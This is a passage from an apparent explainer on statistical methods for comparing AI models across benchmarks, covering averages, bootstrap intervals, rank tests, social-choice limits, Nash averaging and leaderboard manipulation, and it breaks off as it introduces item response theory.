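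Some researchers take the reference point from the systems they are comparing. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, divides each result in some of its charts by the best method's result in the same environment. This works for a comparison within one paper, but it would be a poor way to track progress over time, because every new record would lower the normalised scores of all the older systems.

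### Arithmetic and geometric means

Normalising by one competitor's scores can make either of two systems look better, depending on which one is the baseline. Suppose system A scores 10 and 40 on two tasks, and system B scores 20 on both. Dividing by B's scores gives A an arithmetic mean of 1.25 and B a mean of 1. Dividing by A's scores reverses those means.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
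|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's score divided by A's | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| A's score divided by B's | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

By the arithmetic mean, B is 25% better than A when A is the reference, but A is 25% better than B when B is the reference. The geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n numbers, makes them equal with either reference.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for comparing computer speeds because the choice of reference system doesn't affect the ranking. The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so changing the reference system multiplies every system's result by the same constant.

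Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". What matters about a computer, he argued, is how long it takes to do the work. He took an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article, with three processors and two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the workload:

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
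|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 (weight 0.6) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time for program 2 (weight 0.4) | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the longest to finish the workload, but the geometric mean makes it the fastest. Smith's advice was to add up the times first and normalise afterwards. (Fleming and Wallace had used the same table to make the point that raw times should be added.)

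AI researchers can follow this advice when there is something meaningful to add, such as the cost of completing a set of jobs. Usually there isn't, since nobody has a use for the sum of a Pong score and a Chopper Command score. The geometric mean is then a reasonable way to avoid depending on a reference system, but it leaves several problems unsolved:

- **Zeros and negative scores.** One zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, and negative numbers can leave it undefined. Both occur in practice, because an agent can do worse than random play. One workaround is the shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every score and subtracts it again at the end. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, uses it to compare mathematical solvers. But the constant can decide the winner. Take one system that scores 0 and 100 and another that scores 5 and 5. If the constant is 1, the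 first system gets 9.0 and wins. If it is 0.1, the first system gets 3.1 and loses. The second gets 5 both times.
- **The floor.** The reference system cancels out, but a floor that we subtract does not. If random guessing scores 5 on both tasks in the first example, A is left with 5 and 35, and B with 15 and 15. The geometric means are 13.2 and 15.0, so the tie is gone.
- **Weights.** A and B tie only if the two tasks matter equally. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B is 15% ahead, and if we swap the weights, it is 13% behind. Choosing a type of mean doesn't settle which tasks matter more.
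- **Accuracy or errors.** A system with accuracies of 98% and 60% has a lower geometric mean than one with 90% and 70% (76.7 against 79.4). But if we use error rates, the first system wins easily, with 8.9 against 17.3. The arithmetic mean gives the same order for accuracies and errors.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

An average can also depend too much on one exceptional task. The median avoids this by using only the middle of the range. The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In this made-up example, each measure picks a different winner:

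| System | Normalised scores on eight tasks, in ascending order | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 9.2 | **1.50** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.60 | **0.90** | 0.70 |
| R | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

P has the highest mean because of a single task. Q has the highest median although it fails almost completely on three of the eight tasks, and its median would be the same if it had scored 0.8 on those three. The IQM takes one of those failures into account, and R ranks first on it. But P's IQM would not change if its score of 9.2 fell to 0.7, nor would Q's if its two zeros rose to 0.1.

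The choice of average can decide whether AI counts as superhuman. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) lists the human-normalised score for each game, averaged across four agents. The mean over the 26 games is 1.10, which is above the human level of 1, but the median is 0.67 and the interquartile mean (IQM) is 0.65. Boxing and Krull supply 41% of the total score, and the agents' average beats the human level in only ten games.

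Lim and colleagues also object to the IQM because it can discard entire games, not just fluke results. They divided the games into the 13 on which the four agents had done best relative to humans and the 13 on which they had done worst. A newer agent, DIAMOND, had a record mean of 1.46, but its average on the first half was 21 times its average on the second, where it did worse than every older agent in the comparison. Some of that gap is due to how the games were sorted, since similar agents tend to do well on the same games. But the sorting can't explain why DIAMOND set a record overall while coming last on the hard half, and neither the mean nor the IQM shows that weakness. Lim and colleagues propose taking the harmonic mean of the two halves, which stays low if either half is low.

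### Performance profiles

Instead of choosing an average, one can plot the whole distribution. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, developed a way of doing this for programs that solve mathematical problems. For each problem p and solver s, they divide the solver's time by the best time of any solver:

r(p, s) = time of solver s on problem p / best time on problem p

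A solver's performance profile is then the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ:

ρ(τ) = (number of problems with r(p, s) ≤ τ) / (number of problems)

At τ = 1, the curve shows how often the solver was fastest. Further right, it shows how often the solver was within a factor of 2, 4 or 10 of the fastest. It levels off at the share of problems the solver can solve at all. A failure counts as a very large ratio, so a problem can be kept even if one solver failed on it. With 100 problems, changing the results on one moves a curve by at most 1 percentage point, so no single problem can dominate.

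In one of Dolan and Moré's tests, the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61% of problems. LOQO and another solver, MINOS, each solved about 70% within four times the best time. A third, SNOPT, was fastest less often than either but solved over 90% given enough time. Users who need speed would choose a different solver from those who need reliability, and an average would have hidden this trade-off.

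The profiles have a weakness when there are more than two solvers. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, illustrate it with three solvers, A, B and C, on five problems. Dividing the times of B and C by the best time on each problem gives different ratios depending on whether A takes part:

| Time divided by best time | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
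|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with A taking part | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| C, with A taking part | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| B, without A | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C, without A | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

C is within a factor of 2 of the best time on three of the five problems and B on only two, so C looks like the runner-up to A. If we remove A, the best times change, and B is within a factor of 2 on all five problems while C is still at three, which puts B ahead. Gould and Scott found the same reversal with real solvers on 207 problems. They suggest drawing a series of profiles, removing the best solver each time. Mittelmann avoids performance profiles altogether, but they remain among the most widely used tools in the field, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026).

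This weakness is serious for tracking AI over time, because a new record-holder would change the curves of all earlier systems. Measuring against fixed reference points solves the problem, as in the version of performance profiles that researchers now use for game-playing agents.

### Counting the uncertainty between training runs

That version comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. It plots the share of runs with a normalised score above each threshold τ, so adding another system doesn't change the existing curves. The paper is mainly about how chance affects results. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and two training runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores. Most earlier papers on Atari 100k had used three or five runs per game and reported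 only the median, without indicating how much it might vary.

To find out how much it varies, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms, and a variant of one of them, 100 times on each of the 26 games. With extra runs for one algorithm, the total was 18,200 runs, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to imitate studies that could do only a few.

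The medians varied so much that estimating one reliably took closer to 50–100 runs than the 20 or 30 that researchers often considered enough. Using the median, it took 100 runs to distinguish an algorithm from a copy with scores artificially raised by 10%. The median was also biased with few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median changed by 0.05 between 3 and 100 runs, while the expected IQM changed by only 0.006.

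Because almost nobody has the computing power for 100 runs, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting the interquartile mean (IQM) with a stratified bootstrap interval. For an algorithm with five runs on each of 26 games, the method randomly draws five runs per game, with replacement, and computes the IQM of all 130 scores. It repeats this 50,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Checks against a pool of 200 runs showed that these intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game, but too narrow with three.

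The paper also re-examined published comparisons on Atari and on Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests generalisation. Several looked different afterwards (the names are those of learning algorithms):

| Benchmark | Published comparison | After re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | OTR better than DER | DER may be better |
| Atari 100k | CURL better than DER | Strong evidence that DER is better |
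| Atari 100k | SUNRISE better than DER | Different scoring explains much of the gain |
| Atari, 200 million frames | M-IQN better than Rainbow | Intervals overlap heavily |
| Atari, 200 million frames | C51 much better than DQN | Intervals overlap heavily, for DQN with a newer optimiser |
| Procgen | UCB-DrAC better than PLR | 40–50% chance of being better on a randomly chosen game |

Two of these reversals had more to do with scoring rules than with the number of runs. CURL's score was the highest of ten evaluations during training, while DER's was its score at the end. SUNRISE's was the best of eight settings, chosen separately for each game, which is another example of the best-of-n effect, this time within a single paper. When Agarwal and colleagues gave DER eight "settings" that had no effect and picked the best score, DER closed much of the gap with SUNRISE.

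On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were supposed to improve on. But overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two algorithms are equally good. For example, SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but was with more.

The intervals also cover only the variation expected from repeating the training on the same 26 games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well, on the larger Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider. A forecaster who treats Atari as a sample of some broader ability should use the wider intervals.

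### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who train agents for games and simulated robots now often report the IQM with a bootstrap interval. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) calls it one of the most popular measures of uncertainty. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) follows most of the recommendations on Atari 100k, including the performance profile. Its new agent has an IQM of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the agent it builds on, and does better in 15 of the 26 games.

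Papers often adopt these practices only in part. *XQCfD* (2026) gives the IQM with an interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which is about two-thirds as wide as a 95% interval from the same data. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) reports intervals but puts them around an ordinary mean. Fewer papers show several averages side by side, although the comparison can be revealing. On one of the two metrics in *SUN* (2026), one version of a new method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapses in some runs on the two hardest mazes and the IQM excludes those runs.

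Tanaka and Mahmood warn that many readers misread the interval. It shows how precisely we know an algorithm's typical score, so it shrinks as researchers add runs, even if results vary widely from run to run. In their pendulum-balancing task, about 30 of 100 runs of a standard algorithm failed. Someone who plans to train a single agent would want to know that failure rate, but couldn't learn it from a narrow interval around the average.

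The number of runs has hardly grown. Feigenbaum and colleagues used five per game, and *XQCfD* used ten. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval extended about 90% either side of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Detecting small gains takes far more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning after a model's main training, estimates that detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 16 runs of each method, and a 2-point improvement takes 99.

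Researchers rarely repeat training runs when they study language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on reinforcement learning for these models and found evidence of repeated training in 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents and related topics. Developers normally train a leading commercial model only once because of the cost, so there are no other runs to resample. Usually, nobody knows how much of the model's lead on a benchmark would remain if it were trained again.

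## Tests and rankings over many benchmarks

A model that beats another on nine out of ten benchmarks probably has a real advantage, even if each model was trained only once. Statistical tests for this kind of comparison treat each benchmark as one observation. Most use ranks instead of scores, which avoids averaging numbers in different units.

Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) set out the procedure that many researchers still use. He reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine learning conference. Depending on the year, only about a quarter to a half of the papers that compared algorithms used a statistical procedure to do so, and researchers did not agree on which procedure was right.

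### Comparing two algorithms

For two algorithms, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. We take the difference between their scores on each of N benchmarks and rank the differences by size, ignoring the sign, so that the smallest gets rank 1. Then we add up the ranks of the benchmarks on which the first algorithm won, and do the same for the second. (Ties count half towards each sum.) If the algorithms are equally good, both sums should be close to N(N + 1)/4. The test uses the smaller sum, T. For up to about 25 benchmarks, statistics books list the values of T that count as significant. For more, we calculate

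z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24)

and call the difference significant at the 5% level if z is below −1.96.

Demšar's example compares a decision-tree program on 14 datasets, with and without tuning one setting. The tuned version scored higher on ten, lower on two and the same on two. The rank sums were 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so tuning seems to help.

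The Wilcoxon test still assumes that a large difference on one benchmark matters more than a small difference on another. That is reasonable when both benchmarks measure accuracy, but not when one measures accuracy and the other gives an Elo rating. The sign test avoids this assumption by counting only wins, but it needs a more lopsided result to reach significance. The tuned program's 11 wins out of 14, counting the two ties as one win, are the minimum required.

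Some researchers count only the wins that are statistically significant on their own. Demšar thinks this makes the test less reliable. If one algorithm beat another on all 1,000 datasets, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, even if none of the individual differences were significant.

### Comparing more than two

Seven algorithms form 21 pairs, and if we test each pair at the 5% level, we should expect about one false alarm even if all seven are equally good. Demšar therefore starts with the Friedman test, which checks whether there are any differences at all. On each of N benchmarks, we rank the k algorithms from 1 (best) to k. If R_j is the average rank of algorithm j, the test statistic is

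χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) · [Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4]

Suppose that algorithms A, B, C and D have average ranks of 1.5, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.4 over ten benchmarks. The squares of these ranks add up to 27.06, and k(k + 1)²/4 is 25, so

χ² = 120/20 · (27.06 − 25) = 12.36

The 5% threshold for four algorithms is 7.81, so we can reject the idea that all four are equally good. Demšar's rule of thumb is that this threshold is reliable for more than ten benchmarks and more than five algorithms, so our case is slightly too small. But a corrected version of the statistic, (N − 1)χ²/(N(k − 1) − χ²), is 6.31, which is also well above its threshold of 2.96.

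To find out which algorithms differ, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test. Two algorithms differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q · √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

The value of q depends on the number of algorithms and is 2.569 for four of them at the 5% level, so the critical difference is 2.569 · √(20/60) = 1.48. A and D are 1.9 apart, so they differ significantly. The next largest gap, between A and C, is only 1.4, so we can conclude from these ten benchmarks only that A is better than D.

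If the average ranks stayed the same, it would take 12 benchmarks to separate A from C and 45 to separate A from B. Few comparisons of AI models include 45 benchmarks. When Demšar compared four versions of the decision-tree program on the 14 datasets, the Friedman test found a significant difference, but the Nemenyi test was too weak to identify which versions differed. *MARS* (2026) describes the Nemenyi test as conservative and prone to missing real differences when there are few datasets. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) proposes more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs.

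Asking a narrower question also makes differences easier to detect. If researchers only want to compare A with the other three, they make three comparisons instead of six. The value of q is then 2.394, the critical difference falls to 1.38, and A's lead over C becomes significant. But they have to choose A before seeing the results. If they choose it because it came first, they are again taking the best of n attempts.

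### When a third algorithm changes the verdict

An algorithm's average rank depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, consider this a reason to abandon the Nemenyi test. In their first example, algorithm P scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on ten others, and algorithm Q does the reverse. The two are evenly matched, so any sensible test of P against Q gives a p-value of 1. Three more algorithms then join the comparison, two of which beat P on all twenty datasets but lose to Q on the first ten. P's average rank is now 4 and Q's is 2.5, and Q is significantly better under the Nemenyi test.

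Including weaker versions of an algorithm in a comparison can easily make it look significantly better than an equally good rival, whether by accident or on purpose. Suppose a researcher compares a new algorithm, three weaker versions of it and an older rival on 20 benchmarks. The new algorithm and the rival each win ten. When the rival loses, it also loses to the three weaker versions and comes fifth, whereas the new algorithm never comes lower than second. The new algorithm's average rank is therefore 1.5 and the rival's is 3. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference for five algorithms, which is 1.36, so the new algorithm appears significantly better even though the two won equally often. AI companies often release several sizes of a model at once, so leaderboards contain many families of related models.

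Adding algorithms to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two others. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, the sign test detected the difference between two algorithms 94% of the time. When three much stronger algorithms were added, the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. With real classifiers on 54 datasets, the mean-rank test found the difference between one pair significant for seven of the ten possible choices of two other classifiers, and not significant for the remaining three. The Wilcoxon test gives that pair a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are included.

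They advise running the Wilcoxon or sign test on each pair separately, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of pairs. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes the main collection of datasets for time series classification, reports dropping the Nemenyi test in favour of pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. With 21 pairs, that correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

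### The Bayesian alternative

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) go further in *Time for a Change* and want to abandon significance tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the algorithms were equally good, but researchers want to know how likely it is that one algorithm is better, given the results. Also, no two algorithms are exactly equal, so with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. On one medical dataset, the p-value for two classifiers was 0.077 with 15 test results and 0.048 with 100, although the differences in accuracy were under one percentage point.

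A Bayesian test starts with a prior belief about the likely differences between two algorithms, updates it on the results, and gives a probability for each of three possibilities: the first algorithm is better by a margin that matters, the second is, or the two are practically equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues treat two algorithms as practically equivalent if their accuracy differs by less than 1%. They describe a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test and a hierarchical test that also uses the separate results on each dataset.

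In Demšar's example, tuning raised the score (which runs from 0 to 1) by more than 0.01 on six of the 14 datasets and changed it by less than that on the other eight. If we start by treating every split between clear gains, clear losses and negligible differences as equally likely, a rough calculation gives only about a 30% probability that clear gains are more common than negligible differences. The Wilcoxon test found a significant improvement in the same data. Both results can be right, because tuning almost never hurts but often makes too little difference to matter.

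The Bayesian answer depends on the prior and on how small a difference we treat as negligible. The calculation above also ignores the size of the gains. The signed-rank version, which accounts for their size, would give a result more favorable to tuning.

### The choice of benchmarks

All of these tests assume that the benchmarks are independent. Suppose each of the ten benchmarks in our worked case has a near-copy that ranks the algorithms the same way. The average ranks don't change, but N is now 20. The Friedman statistic doubles to 24.72 and the critical difference falls to 1.05, so A is now significantly better than C, and B is significantly better than D, even though the copies tell us nothing new about the algorithms.

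Benchmarks also differ in how much they affect the overall conclusions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) repeated its analysis of nine AI agent benchmarks, leaving out one at a time. The conclusions depended on which benchmark was left out, and were particularly sensitive to removing CORE-Bench Hard, which had the most runs, the widest range of accuracies and the highest estimated signal-to-noise ratio. Adding benchmarks that are noisy, or on which models score similarly, would stabilise a ranking less than their number suggests.

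"The Benchmark Lottery", a 2021 paper by Dehghani and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration that rankings depend on the choice of tasks. It recalculates the results of several popular suites using only some of their tasks. SuperGLUE, a language suite, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Among some 55 models, six different ones came first depending on which four were used. Almost 60 of the 70 choices gave a different top three.

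On VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks in three categories, each category had a different winner among 32 models. Some individual tasks even ranked the models in roughly the opposite order to the overall score. The results on Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, are stranger still:

| Tasks included | Best model |
|---|---|
| Full benchmark | B |
| Text only | L |
| Retrieval only | S |
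| ListOps only | R |
| Images only | S |
| Paths only | P |
| All except paths | T |
| All except retrieval | B |
| All except ListOps | S |
| All except text | B |

Model B had the best overall score without being the best at any one task. It may suit someone who wants a general-purpose model, but someone with a single task in mind would do better with another.

These suites are now of historical interest. Many of the models were variants of the same design, and their scores were so close that small changes could reorder them. A suite with a wider range of models would have a more stable order overall. The problem remains near the top of a leaderboard, where models tend to have similar scores, and these are the scores used to draw record curves.

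### Benchmarks as voters

If different tasks favour different models, combining them is much like holding an election. Each task is a voter, each model is a candidate, and a task's ranking of the models is its ballot. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining ballots has all the properties one would like. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks. With at least three models, no rule that uses only the rankings on each task can meet all of these conditions:

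- The rule gives a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings (universality).
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall (Pareto efficiency).
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models take part (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single task always decides the overall order (non-dictatorship).

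Their example has nine tasks and three models, X, Y and Z. A fourth model, W, joins later:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

One way to rank the models is by majority. X beats Y on six of nine tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five. These results form a cycle, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking and fails universality.

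Another way to rank models is to count how often each one beats another, over all tasks and opponents. Dividing by the number of comparisons gives the mean win rate, which many leaderboards use. Before W joins, X and Y have ten wins each and Z has seven. W then loses to Y on all nine tasks but to X on only six, which breaks the tie and puts Y ahead of X by 19 wins to 16. Ranking by wins gives the same order as ranking by average rank, so Benavoli and colleagues' objection to the Nemenyi test is also about irrelevant alternatives.

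We could also rank the models by one task and ignore the rest. This satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship, but it makes the ranking depend on a single benchmark again.

Both problems occur with real language models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used results on the 57 subjects of MMLU from HELM, a suite that records several measures for each model, and treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. On a history subject, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects and cycles in 51.

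Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of ballots, but real benchmarks produce only some of those sets. When Gordienko and colleagues tried many combinations of models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random ballots. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy and 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

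They also identify patterns of ballots that guarantee a consistent result. In one, called single-peaked preferences, the models can be arranged in a line (from small to large, say) so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. If no such pattern exists, they advise checking whether the majority ranking is consistent anyway. If it isn't, one can look for a model that beats every other, and failing that, for the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, another repository, majority voting gave a full ranking for 40 and an overall winner for 21 more. In 18 of the other 19, it at least ruled out some models.

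The theorem also doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use more than the order of the models. X's lead over Y in average score stays the same when other models are added, as long as the reference points for normalising the scores are fixed. But the ranking depends on how many points a win on one task is worth relative to a win on another, and Zhang and Hardt show that this can matter just as much.

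### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree and how easily its overall ranking changes. Their measure of disagreement, or diversity, is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. It is closely related to the Friedman test:

diversity = 1 − χ²/(N(k − 1))

In our worked case, this comes to 1 − 12.36/30 = 0.59.

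For benchmarks that average scores, they tested stability by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings all models' scores on the task closer together without changing their expected order, so the task counts for less in the average. They then looked for the mixture of noise that would change the overall ranking most. They recorded the share of model pairs that switched places and the furthest any model moved, as a share of the whole ranking:

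| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that switched | Furthest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across all the benchmarks of this type, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 when instability was measured by switched pairs and 0.77 when measured by the furthest move. For 11 benchmarks that rank by win rate, Zhang and Hardt started with the top 20% of models and looked for the weaker models whose addition would most change the order of that top group. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50, but in more than half of these benchmarks at least one model moved at least half the length of the ranking.

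These are worst cases, because the noise was chosen to do as much damage as possible and could leave as little as 1% of a task's answers intact. On OpenLLM, requiring at least half of the answers to stay intact reduced the share of pairs that switched from 54% to 13%. Part of the relationship is also mathematically necessary, because if all tasks produce the same order, no choice of weights can change it. Beyond this, the experiments showed that none of the real benchmarks did much better than a simple mixture of identical and random tasks.

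A forecaster who combines many different benchmarks to avoid relying on one has to rely more on the weights given to each. It makes sense to recalculate the trend with several sets of weights and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed a way to calculate the weights automatically, so that duplicated tasks gain no extra influence. They called it Nash averaging, after the Nash equilibrium in game theory. Their method treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses an agent, or a mixture of agents, to get a high score, while the opponent chooses task weights to keep that score low. An agent's Nash average is its average score under the opponent's best weights.

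Suppose agent X scores 0.9 on task 1 and 0.3 on task 2, while agent Y scores 0.5 and 0.6. If task 1 has weight q, then X averages 0.3 + 0.6q and Y averages 0.6 − 0.1q. The opponent chooses q to make the higher average as low as possible, which happens when the two are equal, at q = 3/7.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Equal weights, with a copy of task 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
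| Nash average, with or without the copy | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With equal weights, adding a copy of task 2 puts Y ahead. Under Nash averaging, the two copies share the weight of 4/7 that task 2 had before, and nothing changes. If several sets of weights suit the opponent equally well, the method takes the most even one, so the result is unique. (Balduzzi and colleagues originally used a more complicated game, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that this simpler one gives the same answer.)

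The method also works for agents that play each other, where adding many copies of an opponent that an agent beats inflates the agent's Elo rating. Elo ratings also can't represent cycles, which occur in practice. In one set of Go results, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner for two of these three pairings.

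Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting human players as one agent. The humans tied for first place, although several programs had higher ordinary averages. The researchers concluded that the set of games was skewed towards those that programs do well on, and that AI had not yet surpassed humans on Atari. The tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because all agents that receive any weight in the equilibrium have the same Nash average by construction, as X and Y do above. The humans therefore only needed to be much better at a few games, which the opponent would then weight heavily. The software also found one equilibrium without checking that it was the one with the most even weights.

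The researchers list several limits. The weights are only as good as the selection of agents and tasks, the user cannot adjust them, and a small change in the data can shift them sharply. The adversarial set-up is also harsh, because if every agent scored zero on one task, the opponent would put all the weight on that task and all the agents would tie. For Atari, the researchers prevented this by rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. A very hard new benchmark could have a similar effect on a comparison of language models.

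The main drawback for tracking progress is that new agents can change the task weights. If an agent that scores 0.9 on both tasks joins X and Y, all weights suit the opponent equally well, so the method falls back on equal weights and X moves ahead of Y. Nash averaging protects against copies, but not against irrelevant alternatives in general, and the protection against copies holds only for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a counterexample from another kind of game and proposes other equilibrium ratings to replace Nash averaging.

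### Ranking language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models asks how easily a developer could manipulate a ranking. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated on how many tasks a developer would have to train a model directly to bring it to the top. They did this for every model on two leaderboards and took the median:

| Way of combining tasks | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
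|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Mean score | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | |

The mean win rate is hardest to manipulate because it limits what a developer can gain from any one task. A model that already beats 95% of its rivals on a task can gain only 5 percentage points there, even if training on the answers raises its score from 60% to 100%. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under this rule, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because a computer can check all of the roughly 17 million subsets of 24 tasks.

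The study covers only manipulation by training on the test. A developer could also add weaker versions of its own model to the leaderboard, which would raise the model's mean win rate but leave its mean score unchanged. So although ranking by mean win rate best resists training on the test, it is more vulnerable than ranking by mean score to this other kind of manipulation.

The Kemeny-Young method is a compromise between majority voting and counting wins. It picks the overall ranking that contradicts the fewest individual results. In the example with nine tasks, the order X, Y, Z contradicts 10 of the 27 results and every other order contradicts at least 12, so X comes first. X stays first after W joins, although the method doesn't guarantee this. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) had language models rank each other's answers, combined the rankings in several ways, and found that the Kemeny-Young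 method agreed best with human rankings.

Others question whether there should be a single ranking. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) examines LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which gives each model a single rating. In the paper's example, 40% of users dislike all of the top three models, so users in that group who try only those three won't find one they like. The paper argues that a large group with similar tastes should have a model it likes near the top, even if that model's average rating is lower.

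A simpler safeguard is to publish checks alongside the ranking. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record performance, suggests reporting how many tasks the leading model wins and how few tasks it would take to overturn its lead. It acknowledges that a fragile lead is hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the model depends on a few tasks or that the benchmark is diverse.

None of these rankings can be used to plot AI progress over time. A model's average rank and mean win rate get worse whenever stronger models enter the comparison, and the best model of each year has a rank close to 1 whether it is slightly or vastly better than its predecessor. To measure how much better it is, a forecaster has to put the underlying scores on a common scale.

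## Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can compare two AI models that never took the same test if other models took both tests. The shared models' scores show how much harder one test is than the other, and analysts can then adjust for the difference. Placing two tests on one scale this way is called linking.

The mathematics comes from exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, item response theory began in educational testing as a way to compare students who had sat different papers. Suppose next year's exam repeats ten of this year's questions. If next year's students do better on those ten, they are probably stronger, and if their overall marks are lower all the same, the new questions must be harder. In the theory's common two-parameter form, a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

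P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

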